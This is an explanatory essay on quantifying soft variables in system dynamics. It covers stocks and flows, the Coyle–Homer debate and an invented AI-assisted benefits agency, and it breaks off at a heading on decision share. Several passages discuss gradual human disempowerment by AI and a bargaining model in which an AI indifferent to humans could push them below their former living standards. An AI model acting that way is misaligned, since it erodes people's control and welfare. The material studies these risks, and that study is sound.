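# Operationalizing soft variables such as human leverage and institutional competence

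## What soft variables are and how they enter a model

A soft variable is a quantity that affects how a system behaves but has no agreed unit or measuring instrument. Examples include trust in a government office, morale in a factory and the competence of a ministry. People often judge that one team has better morale than another, and act on that judgment, but they can't state the difference as they could with weight or cash. Operationalizing a soft variable means defining it and specifying how to put a number on it, precisely enough that someone else could repeat the exercise and get roughly the same answer.

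The problem comes up whenever somebody simulates an organisation or a society. Practitioners of system dynamics, a method of simulating social systems as accumulations and feedback loops, have faced it since the 1960s and still disagree about when to quantify soft variables at all. More recently, researchers who worry that AI will weaken human control over society have run into it too. Two of the quantities they care about are human leverage, meaning how much a societal system's behaviour depends on what humans do or want, and institutional competence, meaning how well an institution can carry out its tasks.

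### Stocks, flows and feedback

System dynamics started with things that are easy to count. In *The beginning of system dynamics*, a 1989 speech, Jay Forrester recalled that managers at General Electric could not explain why their household appliance plants worked three or four shifts in some years and laid off half the staff a few years later. Forrester learned how the company made its hiring and inventory decisions, then used those rules to calculate inventories, employees and orders on paper, week by week. He found that employment could swing up and down even if incoming orders never changed. When he later modelled young technology companies to guide his work on the board of one, he had to include leadership qualities, the way managers set goals and the pattern of influence at the top.

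Inventories and employees are stocks. A stock is an accumulation that keeps its level when everything flowing in and out stops. A flow is the rate at which a stock fills or drains, in the stock's own unit per unit of time. Sterman, in *Stocks and Flows*, a chapter of the textbook *Business Dynamics* (2000), compares a stock to the water in a bathtub and gives the exact relationship:

Stock(t) = Stock(t₀) + ∫ [Inflow(s) − Outflow(s)] ds, with s running from t₀ to t

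A stock equals its value at the starting time t₀, plus everything that has flowed in since, minus everything that has flowed out. Sterman uses the AIDS epidemic as an example. The United Nations AIDS programme estimated that 33.4 million people worldwide had HIV or AIDS in December 1998, which is a stock. There were 5.8 million new infections and 2.5 million deaths a year, so the stock was growing by 3.3 million a year. If new infections had halved overnight, the stock would still have grown by 0.4 million a year.

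To tell stocks from flows, Sterman suggests imagining a snapshot of the system. Anything an observer could count or measure in the snapshot is a stock, and anything that can be measured only over time is a flow. The test also applies to states of mind. A traveller who has one bad flight and never uses that airline again will still believe the service is poor after it improves, because they have no new experience to change the belief. Modellers usually treat trust, morale and reputation as stocks for this reason.

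A causal loop diagram shows variables joined by arrows, each with a sign. *A system dynamics glossary* (Ford, 2019) defines a plus to mean that the affected variable moves in the same direction as its cause, and a minus to mean that it moves in the opposite direction. Arrows that form a closed ring make a feedback loop, and multiplying the signs around the ring gives the loop's type. A positive product makes a reinforcing loop, which on its own produces exponential growth or collapse. A negative product makes a balancing loop, which pulls a stock towards some level and holds it there.

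Sterman (2001), in *System Dynamics Modeling*, shows how such a map becomes a simulation, using the launch of a new product. People who have adopted the product talk about it, the talk persuades others, and then there are more people to talk: a reinforcing loop. Each adoption also uses up one potential adopter, which slows later adoption: a balancing loop. To simulate this, Sterman makes potential adopters and adopters into two stocks, joins them with a flow, and writes an equation for the flow:

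adoption rate = potential adopters × contacts per person per year × (adopters ÷ total population) × probability of adoption after a contact

Early on, the reinforcing loop dominates and adoption accelerates. Later, the pool of potential adopters runs low and the number of adopters levels off. A trajectory's behaviour mode is its shape, such as growth, levelling off or collapse, rather than its exact values.

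The diagram alone would not have given that shape, since it shows the direction of each influence but not its strength or what accumulates where. People are not very good at working out the shape by intuition either. In a test Sterman reports, graduate students at an elite business school saw graphs of the water flowing into and out of a bathtub and had to draw the water level over time. The task takes only simple arithmetic, but the average score was 46%.

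### How a soft variable gets into the equations

In the adoption equation, a researcher could count the people and their conversations, but the last factor, whether a conversation persuades somebody, depends on enthusiasm, credibility and taste. Soft variables typically enter a model this way, by raising or lowering another number that already has a unit.

*Model Building with Soft Variables* (Hayward, Jeffs and colleagues, 2014) works through a case with almost the same structure. In 1978, Burbeck, Raine and Stark modelled the riots in Los Angeles (1965), Detroit (1967) and Washington (1968) as epidemics, with rioters recruiting sympathisers by word of mouth and dropping out after a while. They used only counts of people and incidents. They discussed the rioters' enthusiasm but treated their contagiousness as constant. Hayward and colleagues let enthusiasm vary, although nobody records it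 the way police record arrests. In their model, it rises with the size of the riot and the strength of the cause, falls as arrests add up, and affects how many people join and how long they stay.

Modelers usually connect a quantity without a unit to one that has a unit through a multiplier, a number that equals 1 under reference conditions and raises or lowers the other variable. Martin (1997), in *Mistakes and Misunderstandings*, an MIT teaching paper, builds one for a population of aardvarks. An aardvark lives about ten years, so with plenty of food 0.1 of the population dies each year. Births add 0.3 of the population each year. A savannah of 1,000 acres supports at most 500 animals. Crowding raises the death rate, but no formula gives the amount, so Martin uses a table function, which is a curve defined by a short list of points. The input is the number of aardvarks divided by 500. The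 multiplier is 1 for inputs up to 0.4, 1.05 at 0.6, 1.5 at 0.8 and 3 at 1.0. With 400 aardvarks, the input is 0.8 and the death rate is 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 a year, so 120 are born, 60 die and the population grows by 60. At 500, the death rate reaches 0.3, births equal deaths and growth stops.

Martin based the two ends of this curve on facts about aardvarks but chose the bend between them by judgement. Errors in that judgement can be hard to see. Martin's earlier version of the curve stopped at an input of 1.0, so the death rate could never exceed 0.3. When the birth rate was raised to 0.4, an equally plausible figure, the simulated population grew without limit. Adding points beyond 1.0 (5 at 1.2, 8 at 1.4 and so on) fixed the problem.

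Input and output in Martin's curve are both pure ratios, which makes the curve useful for soft variables. A ratio needs a reference value, the level of the variable at a stated time and place, but no unit. Gregory Hennessy uses this approach for customer satisfaction in The Systems Thinker's *Modeling “Soft” Variables*. The modeller sets satisfaction to 1 at the start of the simulation, without claiming that this level is high or low. Suppose 200 customers per telephone representative would keep it at 1, and managers might estimate that 300 would lower it by 20 percent. That gives two points of a table function, with a workload ratio of 1 matched to satisfaction of 1 and a ratio of 1.5 matched to 0.8. The second point is a guess based on experience, which Hennessy says is the only data available for many soft variables.

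### What "soft" can mean

The word "soft" covers three situations that call for different work. In one, nobody has measured the variable, although someone could. Sterman (2002), in *All Models Are Wrong*, uses "soft" to mean unmeasured, and points out that within living memory there were no national income accounts and no psychological inventories for depression. He thinks variables often go unmeasured because nobody considered them important. General Motors, for example, had ignored how buyers weigh a new car against a good used one coming off a lease, because its managers regarded these as separate markets. A system dynamics model of car leasing led the company to create new market research instruments to measure how buyers make this comparison.

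Customer satisfaction is a harder case because there is nothing to count directly. Researchers have to use proxies, measurable indicators such as survey answers that stand in for the quantity itself. Hennessy notes that a reading from a ruler marked in 32nds of an inch can be off by a 64th, and that is roughly the only error. To measure satisfaction, somebody must first invent the unit and then build the instrument, and both steps can add to the ordinary measurement error. Better surveys reduce the error, but they still measure satisfaction indirectly.

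Other concepts are not yet defined well enough to measure, even through proxies. Before treating a concept as a variable, Hayward and colleagues ask whether it is one thing or several, whether it has a clear order (so that one can say which of two cases has more of it), and how someone could in principle measure it. If the order is ambiguous, the concept may be several variables under one name, and then collecting more data will not help until someone separates them. Human influence over a whole society is probably such a concept.

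### The gradual disempowerment hypothesis

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the main reason for quantifying human influence in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that humans could lose control of their societies step by step, without any AI system seizing power. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests reasonably well today, they say, partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. Both reasons weaken as AI replaces human participation. For instance, a government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to care whether its citizens are represented. Losses in one area also worsen losses in others, since economic power brings political influence, which brings more economic power. Humanity would end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes,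 and they think this could be effectively irreversible. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this scenario and a related one.

In system dynamics terms, this hypothesis claims that reinforcing loops will outweigh balancing ones. A causal map can't show whether they will, because the same map is compatible with human influence dipping and levelling off and with its collapse. The outcome depends on the strengths of the loops, so simulating the hypothesis requires numbers for human influence and for what raises and lowers it. Ordinary statistics such as output are a poor substitute, because Kulveit and colleagues expect that output could boom while human influence shrinks. Some simulations already exist. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) has a variable for human institutional capacity, and *The enrichment paradox*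 (2026) has equations for human capability and delegation to AI.

The underlying concept is less settled than the equations make it appear. Kulveit and colleagues propose some metrics but say that many of these systems have no external reference point to measure against. They also leave open where the critical thresholds lie and how to tell AI that augments people from AI that displaces them. Even within the single domain of military systems, gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

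### A benefits agency that uses AI

A whole society is too large to think through on paper, so this example uses one benefits agency, which decides who receives housing and disability payments. An AI system drafts the decisions and human reviewers check them. The agency and all the numbers here are invented.

| Quantity | What it is in the model | Invented starting value |
|---|---|---|
| AI-drafted decisions | flow | 100,000 a month |
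| Human reviewers | stock | 200 people |
| Cases one reviewer can check properly | rate per person | 250 a month |
| Oversight capacity | reviewers × cases each | 50,000 checks a month |
| Load | decisions ÷ capacity | 2 |

At a load of 2, either half the decisions are issued without a proper check, or the reviewers cover all of them, at 500 cases each, and give every case half the time it needs.

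The agency has three soft variables. Oversight capacity is how many decisions of a stated kind humans can check to a stated standard in a given time. It is soft because the 250 depends entirely on what "properly" means, even though the calculation only multiplies two numbers. Once the agency settles that meaning, it could measure the figure by timing a sample of careful reviews. Public trust here means claimants' confidence that the agency will treat their cases correctly. The agency cannot test this directly and would have to infer it from surveys, appeals and complaints. Human leverage is the extent to which the agency's decisions depend on what its reviewers, managers and claimants do or want. The agency cannot infer it from the staff list, because 200 people who approve every draft they see have very little leverage, however many checks they record.

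These quantities also affect each other. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of AI systems wears down the cognitive capacities that reliable oversight requires. Theirs is a position paper that draws on earlier work about automation, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its speed. In the agency, the effect would create a reinforcing loop in which overloaded reviewers rely on the AI's drafts, lose practice at judging cases for themselves, and can then check fewer cases properly. If the 250 fell to 200, capacity would drop to 40,000 and load would rise to 2.5, which would push reviewers to rely on the drafts even more. If managers respond to the load by hiring, they create a balancing loop. Which loop dominates depends on how fast skill fades and how fast the agency can recruit and train, and the agency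 has measured neither.

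## Deciding whether to put numbers on soft variables

The benefits agency does not know how fast its reviewers lose skill when they rely on the AI's drafts. It could guess the rate and simulate, leave skill out of the model, or draw the feedback loops without simulating them. Modellers have defended all three options, and system dynamics practitioners argued about them most directly around 2000.

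### Forrester's zero-effect argument

In the "Models" chapter of *Industrial Dynamics*, Forrester (1961) complained that people would not start a model until they knew every constant accurately. As a result, they often left out intangible influences on decisions because nobody could measure them. He argued that leaving out a variable is the same as saying its effect is zero, "probably the only value that is known to be wrong".

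Forrester distinguished precision from accuracy. A precise statement is specific and sharply defined and an accurate one matches the real world, so an equation can be precise and still wrong. He thought much of a model's value came from its precision. Writing an equation makes people state how strong they think an influence is, and they may then find that their beliefs about the parts can't produce the behaviour they expect of the whole. He also wanted people to build the model before collecting data, since one of its first uses is to work out which data are worth collecting.

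Some modellers still omit soft variables, arguing that this is more scientific than making up values. Sterman quotes Forrester's sentence against them in *All Models Are Wrong* and says the field should never compromise on it.

If a soft variable acts through a multiplier, leaving it out fixes the multiplier at 1. Forrester was right that 1 is almost certainly wrong, but it may still be closer to the truth than the modeller's guess. Suppose that after a year of AI drafts the agency's reviewers can properly check 0.9 times as many cases as before, so that capacity falls from 50,000 checks a month to 45,000 (these numbers, like all the agency's, are invented). A model that omits skill loss overstates capacity by 5,000. A modeller who includes skill loss and guesses a multiplier of 0.6 gets 30,000, which is 15,000 too low. In general, a guess beats omission only if it gets the direction of the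 effect right and puts the effect at less than twice its true size, which here means a guess between 0.8 and 1.

Feedback makes both mistakes worse. Richardson (2023), in *Building Confidence in Exploratory Models*, points out that setting a multiplier's curve to 1 throughout effectively removes every loop that passes through it, so leaving out skill loss removes the agency's reinforcing loop. Suppose that a 1 percent rise in load lowers the number of cases a reviewer can check properly by s percent, and that the agency hires nobody. When that number falls, load rises in the same proportion, so each trip round the loop multiplies any small drop in the number by about s.

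- With s = 0.5, a one-off dip of 2 percent shrinks to 1 percent, then to half a percent, and dies out.
- With s = 1.5, the same dip grows to about 3 percent, then about 4.5, and goes on growing until something outside the loop stops it.
- Omitting skill loss sets s to 0, and the dip disappears at once.

Leaving the variable out produces the right behaviour mode if its true value is 0.5, while guessing 1.5 produces the wrong one. But if the true value is 1.5, a model without the variable fails to show a collapse.

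Forrester's answer to this was to test the guess, though people who quote his famous sentence don't always include that part. He wrote that for every value a modeller has to guess, there is a range within which the true value almost certainly falls, and the modeller should run the model across that range. Often the result hardly changes, and a better estimate would be wasted effort. Sometimes the whole behaviour of the system changes, as it does here when s passes 1. The modeller then has to measure the value properly, control it so that it stays in a safe range, or redesign the system so that it matters less. Sterman also requires testing, whether the number came from judgement or statistics. The case for guessing depends on this testing, because an untested guess is no safer than leaving the variable out.

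### The Maya model

Geoff Coyle had worked in system dynamics for more than 30 years and was the first person to receive the System Dynamics Society's Lifetime Achievement Award. In *Qualitative Modelling in System Dynamics*, his keynote to the Society's 1999 conference, he asked where the wise limits of quantification lie (Coyle, 1999). Luna-Reyes and Andersen, in *Collecting and Analyzing Qualitative Data*, cite his 2000 paper on the same question for the view that simulations built on uncertain soft variables could be misleading, or at least very fragile.

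Coyle accepted simulations of production or cash flow but worried about equations such as one that multiplies new orders by a "satisfaction multiplier". The modeller has to assume that satisfaction affects orders at all and then choose the shape of the curve, and the errors compound when an equation multiplies several such guesses. Modellers usually reply that they care about general patterns rather than exact numbers. Coyle thought that reasonable in many cases, but less so in consultancy, where a client may want precise answers or believe that the consultant is providing them.

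Coyle's main example was a 1977 simulation by Hosler, Sabloff and Runge of the collapse of the Classic Maya civilisation in Central America in the ninth century. It was based on an explanation that archaeologists had already proposed. The ruling elite's prestige depended on building monuments, so when something threatened that prestige, they built more. They took the labour from farming, food ran short, deaths rose, and the elite built still more monuments, perhaps to placate the gods. Coyle admired the model's small size, about 40 variables, and called it in some ways a masterpiece. He also thought that the loops, drawn as a diagram, explained a collapse.

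The problems began when the modellers chose numbers. They gave a monument a lifetime of 1,000 years. Many of the stones have lasted that long, but Coyle doubted that this had anything to do with how long a monument kept its religious or political meaning. Europeans have drastically altered churches as tastes in worship changed, and have demolished palaces that had stood for centuries. The modellers also assumed that the elite averaged over 75 years, or three generations, when deciding how much to build. This presupposes that the elite had a target for monuments and adjusted towards it in proportion to the gap, and Coyle found "not a shred of evidence" for the 75 years. One curve made desired monuments rise as food ran short, also with no visible data to support it.

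In the simulation, population and monuments grow steadily from AD 450, and construction surges around 700. By 800 there are about 3 million Maya, with an average age of 13. About 3 million then die within ten years, and after about 820 the population is around 10⁻³⁶ people, with an average age of eight months. This does not match the archaeological record. The last few carved monuments date from 889, there is little evidence that ordinary people died out suddenly, and millions of descendants of the Maya live in Guatemala today.

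The failed simulation is a useful finding, although Coyle concluded that the analysis should perhaps have stopped at the diagram. On paper the theory looked like a sufficient explanation, even to Coyle. When simulated with these numbers, it leads to extinction, which doesn't match the record and suggests that the theory is missing something. In the loops as Coyle describes them, commoners can farm, build or starve, but they can't leave, and a reader of the diagram could easily overlook that.

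His complaint about the invented numbers still stands, because an unrealistic result could come from the theory or from the guesses, and a single run can't show which. Forrester's test would have helped. Coyle does not report what happens to the collapse if monuments matter for 200 years instead of 1,000, or if the elite averages over 25 years instead of 75. If extinction follows in every case, the guesses did not cause it, and the theory needs to include another way for people to respond.

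### What would 0.5 mean?

Another of Coyle's objections applies even to a modeller who tests every range. He had drawn a diagram for a large utility company preparing for the Year 2000 problem, the fear that computers would fail when the date changed. One variable was the company's ability to carry out its contingency plans. Coyle asked what 0.5 would mean if this ability were scored from 0 to 1. It could mean that the company can carry out half of its plans, but the score wouldn't show which half. It could also mean that the company can half carry out every plan, but it is unclear what half a plan would be.

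Setting the variable to 1 at a stated date, as The Systems Thinker recommends, defines 1 but not what has halved when the variable reaches 0.5. To define that, the utility would need to tie the variable to something it can count, such as the share of emergency drills its staff complete on time or the share of customers it could supply with its computers down. These measures can differ widely, since the plan for one big city might account for one drill in fifty but a third of all customers. A modeller who hasn't chosen between them can't tell whether a guess of 0.5 is too high or too low.

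So the question works better as a test of definitions than as a reason not to quantify. Some soft variables pass easily once somebody picks the unit. Those that fail have a more basic problem than wide uncertainty, because a range only makes sense between values that mean something. Coyle strongly objected to skipping this step. He quoted a claim that a simulation package had made it possible to model morale, shock and surprise in combat, and called it absurd to suggest that software had solved problems that had defied decades of patient effort.

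### What diagrams are good for

Coyle thought a diagram could be useful even if nobody ever simulated it. It fits onto one page what might take many pages of narrative. It can serve as a meeting agenda that also shows how the items affect one another. Tracing its loops may help explain behaviour, and the diagram can put a narrower calculation in its wider setting. A correctly drawn diagram is also the basis for equations, if someone wants them later.

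Coyle gave the example of a hospital ward for elderly patients with mild psychiatric disorders, who go home after a short stay and often have to come back. A longer stay delays their return up to a point, but beyond it patients become used to the institution and may return sooner. Four relationships in the diagram change direction like this, and Coyle saw little chance of finding the points where they do. Drawing the system still revealed a practical problem. The hospital did not know the true demand, because its formal waiting list left out patients whom family doctors privately knew would soon need a bed. He suggested that a committee meet every quarter to compare the list with what the doctors knew and adjust the length of stay.

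Others shared parts of this view. In 1983, Eric Wolstenholme and Coyle wrote that a rigorous description of a system had value in itself. In a case about the nomads of the Sahel, they doubted that simulation would add much because so many of the parameters were uncertain. Wolstenholme (1999), in *Qualitative vs quantitative modelling*, argued that the need for numbers depends on the purpose of the analysis and its audience, and recommended combining qualitative and quantitative modelling. Nuthmann (1994), in *Using human judgment in system dynamics models of social systems*, had questioned the validity of models that put numbers on human judgement. Coyle described the danger he saw with Nuthmann's phrase "plausible nonsense".

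The case for diagrams is weakest when it moves from a drawing to behaviour over time. Coyle insisted that no author of qualitative work had ever said that one could reliably infer behaviour from a complex diagram. Jack Homer, a system dynamics consultant on the other side of the argument, recalls that Wolstenholme and others did suggest in the early 1980s that one might. Coyle's own examples differ in whether they need this inference. One can see that the ward has two waiting lists without tracing a loop through time, but the claim that the monument loops explain the Maya collapse is an inference about behaviour.

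### Homer and Oliva's reply

In *Maps and models in system dynamics*, Homer and Oliva (2001) argued that simulation "nearly always adds value", even when data and soft variables are very uncertain. Because a simulation model can be formally tested, modellers can use it to draw conclusions about behaviour and policy with a reliability that maps alone rarely allow. Simulating a theory can show that it predicts an extinction that didn't happen, whereas a map of the same theory makes no definite prediction to test. They added that when uncertainty is too great for firm conclusions, simulation can still indicate what information would make them possible.

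Sterman's experiments support the first half of this. He gave 172 subjects at MIT's management school a graph of the number of people entering and leaving a department store each minute. Of these subjects, 94 percent could read off when the most people entered and when the most people left. Only 42 percent could say when the store was fullest, which is the moment when the two curves cross, and 30 percent could say when it was emptiest. As *All Models Are Wrong* notes, the subjects could read the graph but had difficulty with accumulation. The task has no feedback, whereas a causal map of a real organisation may have dozens of feedback loops.

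Richardson (1996), in *Problems for the Future of System Dynamics*, had reached a similar conclusion from the history of the social sciences. He suggested that people have properly inferred behaviour from maps of circular causes only when the map was extremely simple, or when it was a known structure whose behaviour somebody had already checked by simulation.

These findings don't settle the dispute, because they concern systems whose flows are known. The department store graph gave the subjects every number they needed, so a computer would have got the answer right. Coyle was writing about systems in which nobody knows the numbers, where the computer works out exactly what follows from a guess. The experiments show that intuition is a poor substitute for calculation when the numbers are known, but they didn't test whether calculating from poor guesses does better than intuition.

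There was little direct evidence on whether quantified models give more insight than qualitative ones. In his keynote, Coyle mentioned data from a leading consultancy suggesting that they do, but the insights were the consultants' own, not their clients', and he did not know how much weight to give the data. In *Rejoinder to Homer and Oliva* (2001), Coyle said that everyone's position, including his own, rested largely on personal experience and anecdote, and he asked for research that would test those positions.

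By then the two sides were closer than the tone of the exchange suggests. Coyle wrote of "significant agreement" and accepted that quantification may offer value in many cases, though perhaps not enough to justify doing it. He still thought the risks of quantifying were likely to outweigh the benefits when several soft relationships are all poorly understood. Homer and Oliva accepted that maps are useful for describing a problem and its possible causes and solutions, and that some uncertainties are too great for firm conclusions. They recommended simulation "whenever the stakes are significant and time and budget permit", which leaves room for cases where it isn't worth doing. Sterman said that he draws qualitative maps too, but that the people who do this best have long experience of formal models.

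### Grading the evidence

Homer later proposed a way for both kinds of work to coexist. In a 2014 article, and again in the System Dynamics Society blog post *Models, Maps, and Levels of Evidence*, he borrowed a practice from biomedical research, where journals and conferences label how strong a study's evidence is. He grades work on structural evidence, which comes from subject experts and focused studies of cause and effect, and behavioural evidence, which comes from comparing a model's output with time series and historical records. Work earns an A if it has strong evidence of both kinds and its builders can reliably test the model. Work with strong evidence of only one kind earns at most a B, and work with neither gets a C.

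A map can get at most a B because it produces no output to compare with anything. Homer says this scheme would require advocates of maps to accept that their work can never be decisive, and advocates of simulation to accept that a model without sufficient evidence may be no more reliable than a well-developed map.

Suppose somebody builds a model of a soft variable, such as human influence over institutions, from good interviews and sound studies, but nobody has ever recorded that variable over time. The model has only structural evidence and gets a B at most, the same grade as the map it came from. The equations may still help the modeller find contradictions or see which numbers matter, but the conclusions aren't more trustworthy just because a computer produced them.

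Homer has applied this standard to his own work. The National Academies' *Using Systems Applications to Inform Obesity Solutions* (2021) reports a talk in which he presented a model of how communities recover from shocks such as a recession or a pandemic. One variable is "civic muscle", a community's capacity for action and investment. In the simulations, a community that gives equity too low a priority after the shock may never return to its earlier level. Homer described the model as a thought-provoking "toy" with rough estimates for some key parameters, and called for local case studies and long-run data. He said a narrow model may reach an A in days or weeks while a broad one can take months or years, and that beyond a certain combination of breadth and detail, models become too hard to support with data or even to understand. Homer (2019), in *Best practices in system dynamics, revisited*,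 accepts group engagement and consensus as legitimate goals but puts reliability first when he has to choose.

### The argument in the 2020s

The dispute has since moved to models that are simulated, but without much data. Richardson, following Homer, calls these models exploratory and suspects they make up most of the field's simulation work. In 2017 the Society's annual conference asked for papers "rigorously grounded in data", a requirement that would have excluded Forrester's classic models of cities and the world. Richardson also reads a 2018 article by Sterman as suggesting that modelling without hard data is unsuitable for publication.

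Richardson defends exploratory models when the subject is a class of cases rather than one case, when a group needs something to support its discussion, or when a small model can convey an insight from a larger one. His advice includes showing many runs, testing rival explanations, and choosing guessed numbers that are consistent with each other, so that observable ratios stay realistic. For example, the ratio of workers to jobs in a city model must stay near 1, whatever number of jobs per building the modeller has guessed.

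Richardson's case is weaker where he treats agreement with the audience's mental models as something like a goodness-of-fit test, and says that confidence has to grow each time the model behaves as people expect. Such agreement is weak evidence for a model, because the main argument for simulating at all is that people's expectations about these systems are often wrong. Richardson's own example is more persuasive. In his model of how a management science field grows, raising the normal growth rate of practitioners from 15 to 20 percent a year leads to less growth. People can check a surprising result like this against the world.

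The older dispute continued alongside this one. When the *System Dynamics Review* published a list of defining characteristics of system dynamics models, much of the commentary its editors received objected that the list excluded causal loop diagrams. Clancy and Zaini (2024), in *Bridging the Divide*, tried to reconcile the camps by pointing out that diagrams share four of the five characteristics: causal feedback, accumulations and delays, continuous time, and a focus on feedback dynamics. The fifth is that models are equation-based, and they argue that diagrams have "mental equations" in their signed arrows.

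Coyle, Homer and Oliva argued over that last difference. Clancy and Zaini may well help students move between the two kinds of work, but the agency's arrow from load to checking has the same sign whether s is 0.5 or 1.5.

### When to simulate, explore or stop

The arguments on both sides suggest basing the choice to quantify on four things: whether the decision depends on the strength or speed of competing loops, whether a value of 0.5 means something for each soft variable, whether the advice stays the same across the plausible range of each guess, and whether there is a record to compare the model with.

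| Course | When it fits | Example from the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Simulate and act on the result | Loops compete, every variable has a stated meaning, the advice holds across the plausible ranges, and the model matches a record | How many reviewers to hire, after the agency has measured the effect of load on checking |
| Simulate only to explore | Loops compete and the variables have meanings, but the advice changes within the plausible range, or no record exists | Whether a dip in reviewers' skill will correct itself |
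| Stop at the diagram | A key variable has no meaning at 0.5, or the decision doesn't depend on how strong or fast the loops are | Whether human leverage over decisions is falling |

Testing a model across a range of values and comparing it with the historical record are separate conditions because they catch different errors. Varying the numbers shows how much the guesses matter, but no choice of numbers would have let commoners leave in the Maya model, which omitted that option. Comparing a model with what happened can expose such an omission. If a decision is inexpensive and easy to reverse, advice that holds across the ranges may be enough. If it is expensive or irreversible, the agency should also check the model against the record. Cost can also be a reason not to simulate, as Homer and Oliva allowed, and an office with three reviewers has better uses for its money.

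Suppose the agency's managers can say only that s lies somewhere between 0.2 and 1.4. At 0.2 a dip in skill fades almost at once, and at 1.4 it grows, so they can't predict the outcome from the simulation, but they can see that s is the number they need to find out. The agency can then act on any of Forrester's three choices. It can measure s by giving two comparable groups of reviewers different loads for three months and timing a sample of careful checks from each. It can control the effect by reserving part of every reviewer's week for cases without an AI draft, so that practice no longer depends on load. Or it can redesign the process by capping the number of AI-drafted decisions at what the reviewers can check. The second and third steps may be worth taking before anyone knows s.

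If the trial narrows the range to between 0.2 and 0.6, the dip fades in every run, and the managers don't need to hire for fear of a runaway decline. They would still have a load of 2 to deal with. Before starting a large recruitment programme, they could compare the model with a year or two of monthly figures on staff, checks and errors.

Public trust belongs in the exploratory row for now. The agency could define it as the share of surveyed claimants who expect a correct decision, so that 0.5 would mean half of them do. But nobody has measured how that share changes after a run of wrong decisions, so a simulation can do little more than suggest what to ask in the survey.

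Human leverage does not get that far. A diagram can still help, for example by making managers ask whether reviewers ever change a draft and whether those changes have any effect. Trying to write an equation is also worthwhile, even if nobody runs it, because the managers have to say what they mean by leverage. At present they can't say what a leverage of 0.5 means. It might mean that only half of the decisions depend on human judgement, or that every decision depends on it half as much as before, and nobody at the agency could say what a half-dependent decision looks like.

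## Defining human leverage as a quantity

The benefits agency's managers could not write an equation for human leverage because they couldn't say what a leverage of 0.5 would mean. Researchers who study AI and power have proposed several definitions, some with equations. Most treat leverage as one of four things: what a system would lose if people walked out, the share of decisions that people make, how closely outcomes follow what people want, or what people could still secure whatever the other side did. The same agency can score high on one of these and near zero on another in the same month.

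### What a word needs before it becomes a stock

Before giving leverage a stock of its own, a modeller has to settle five things.

- Whose leverage it is, and over what. *Humanity* is a poor answer to the first half. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity as having no defined seat of authority, no explicit objectives and no control loop that anybody designed, so nobody in particular could use its leverage. The reviewers' leverage over which housing claims the agency refuses is a better start.
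- A unit that a second person could count in and get roughly the same number.
- A zero and a maximum that each describe a recognisable state of affairs. Otherwise 0.5 is halfway between two unknowns.
- Inflows and outflows with names. Hiring adds reviewers, and resignations and retirements remove them.
- Persistence. If hiring and departures both stop, 200 reviewers stay 200 reviewers.

The number of reviewers passes all five tests. Leverage can pass the first three, depending on the definition, but it has more trouble with flows and persistence.

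| Definition | What it measures | Zero | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Share of output the system loses if people stop taking part | Nothing is lost | 1: everything stops |
| Decision share | Consequential decisions humans make ÷ all consequential decisions | Humans make none | 1: humans make all of them |
| Responsiveness | Change in outcomes ÷ change in what people want | Outcomes don't move | 1 if outcomes move exactly as far, though they can overshoot |
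| Guaranteed value | What people can secure whatever the other side does ÷ what they could secure alone | They can secure nothing | 1: as much as they could alone |

### Withdrawal

Suppose all 200 reviewers strike for a month. The AI keeps drafting, the agency issues most of the drafts unread, and 90,000 of the usual 100,000 decisions still go out (all figures for this agency are invented). The reviewers' leverage is the share of the usual output that is lost, 1 − 90,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.1.

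Measured leverage depends on what counts as output. Suppose that 90,000 of the usual 100,000 decisions are correct, but only 72,000 of those issued during the strike are. If only correct decisions count as output, the agency has lost 18,000 of its 90,000, and leverage is 0.2. Leverage also depends on time, because within a year the agency might automate the 10,000 decisions that stopped. If the reviewers had been slowing the agency down, output would rise during the strike and leverage would be negative.

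The definition also leaves out the harm withdrawal does to the people who withdraw. If every claimant stopped applying, the agency would have nothing to decide, which gives claimants a leverage of 1. But they would lose their rent money, so their threat to withdraw would not be credible.

Bargaining theory deals with this by looking at what each side is left with if talks fail. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, builds a game-theoretic model in which humans and AI systems divide up the world's resources. Human leverage has two sources. One is dependence, the fraction of its output that the AI would lose without human cooperation. The other is the damage humans could do if bargaining failed, also as a fraction of the AI's full output. If the AI does not care about humans at all, it will accept a deal that leaves them better off than before AI only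 if

dependence + damage > the share of resources humans need to be as well off as before

Suppose humans need a share of 0.3 and dependence is 0.1. If they can't do any damage, they fall short. If they can do damage worth 0.25 of the AI's output, dependence and damage add up to 0.35 and the condition holds. If the AI's output then grows fivefold and humans can still do the same absolute amount of damage, that damage is worth only 0.05 of output, so the sum falls to 0.15 and the condition fails.

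Meeting the condition makes a good deal for humans possible but doesn't ensure one. Mohseni also shows that an AI with enough bargaining power can push humans below their old standard of living even while it depends on them completely, because it only has to give them enough to keep them working. Withdrawal leverage therefore sets an upper limit on what people can demand. Mohseni acknowledges that the model assumes dependence and damage will shrink as AI becomes more capable, and somebody would have to measure whether they do.

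### A ratio computed from stocks

Suppose the agency's supplier releases a better version of the AI, which can handle 5,000 of the 10,000 decisions that a strike would have stopped. The reviewers' leverage immediately falls from 0.1 to 0.05, even though no reviewer has left, forgotten anything or lost a legal right. By this definition, leverage isn't a stock, because it can fall without an outflow.

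Sterman's snapshot test gives the same result. A snapshot of the agency would show how many reviewers it has, how well they can judge a case, how many types of claim need a human signature by law, and what the AI can do. These are stocks, which keep their level unless something changes them. The snapshot would not show leverage, which has to be calculated from what would happen in a strike. On a larger scale, the stocks would be jobs, skills, legal rights and assets on the human side, and installed AI capability on the other.

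A modeller who makes leverage a stock that drains by 10 percent a year has assumed the decline the simulation was meant to test. Hiring 50 reviewers or adding a signature rule would change nothing in that model unless the modeller linked each one to the stock. If the model instead recalculates leverage at every step from the stocks beneath it, both measures affect leverage through the quantities they change. Leverage can then also jump, as it did when the new version arrived, whereas a stock can only change over time.

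### Decision share

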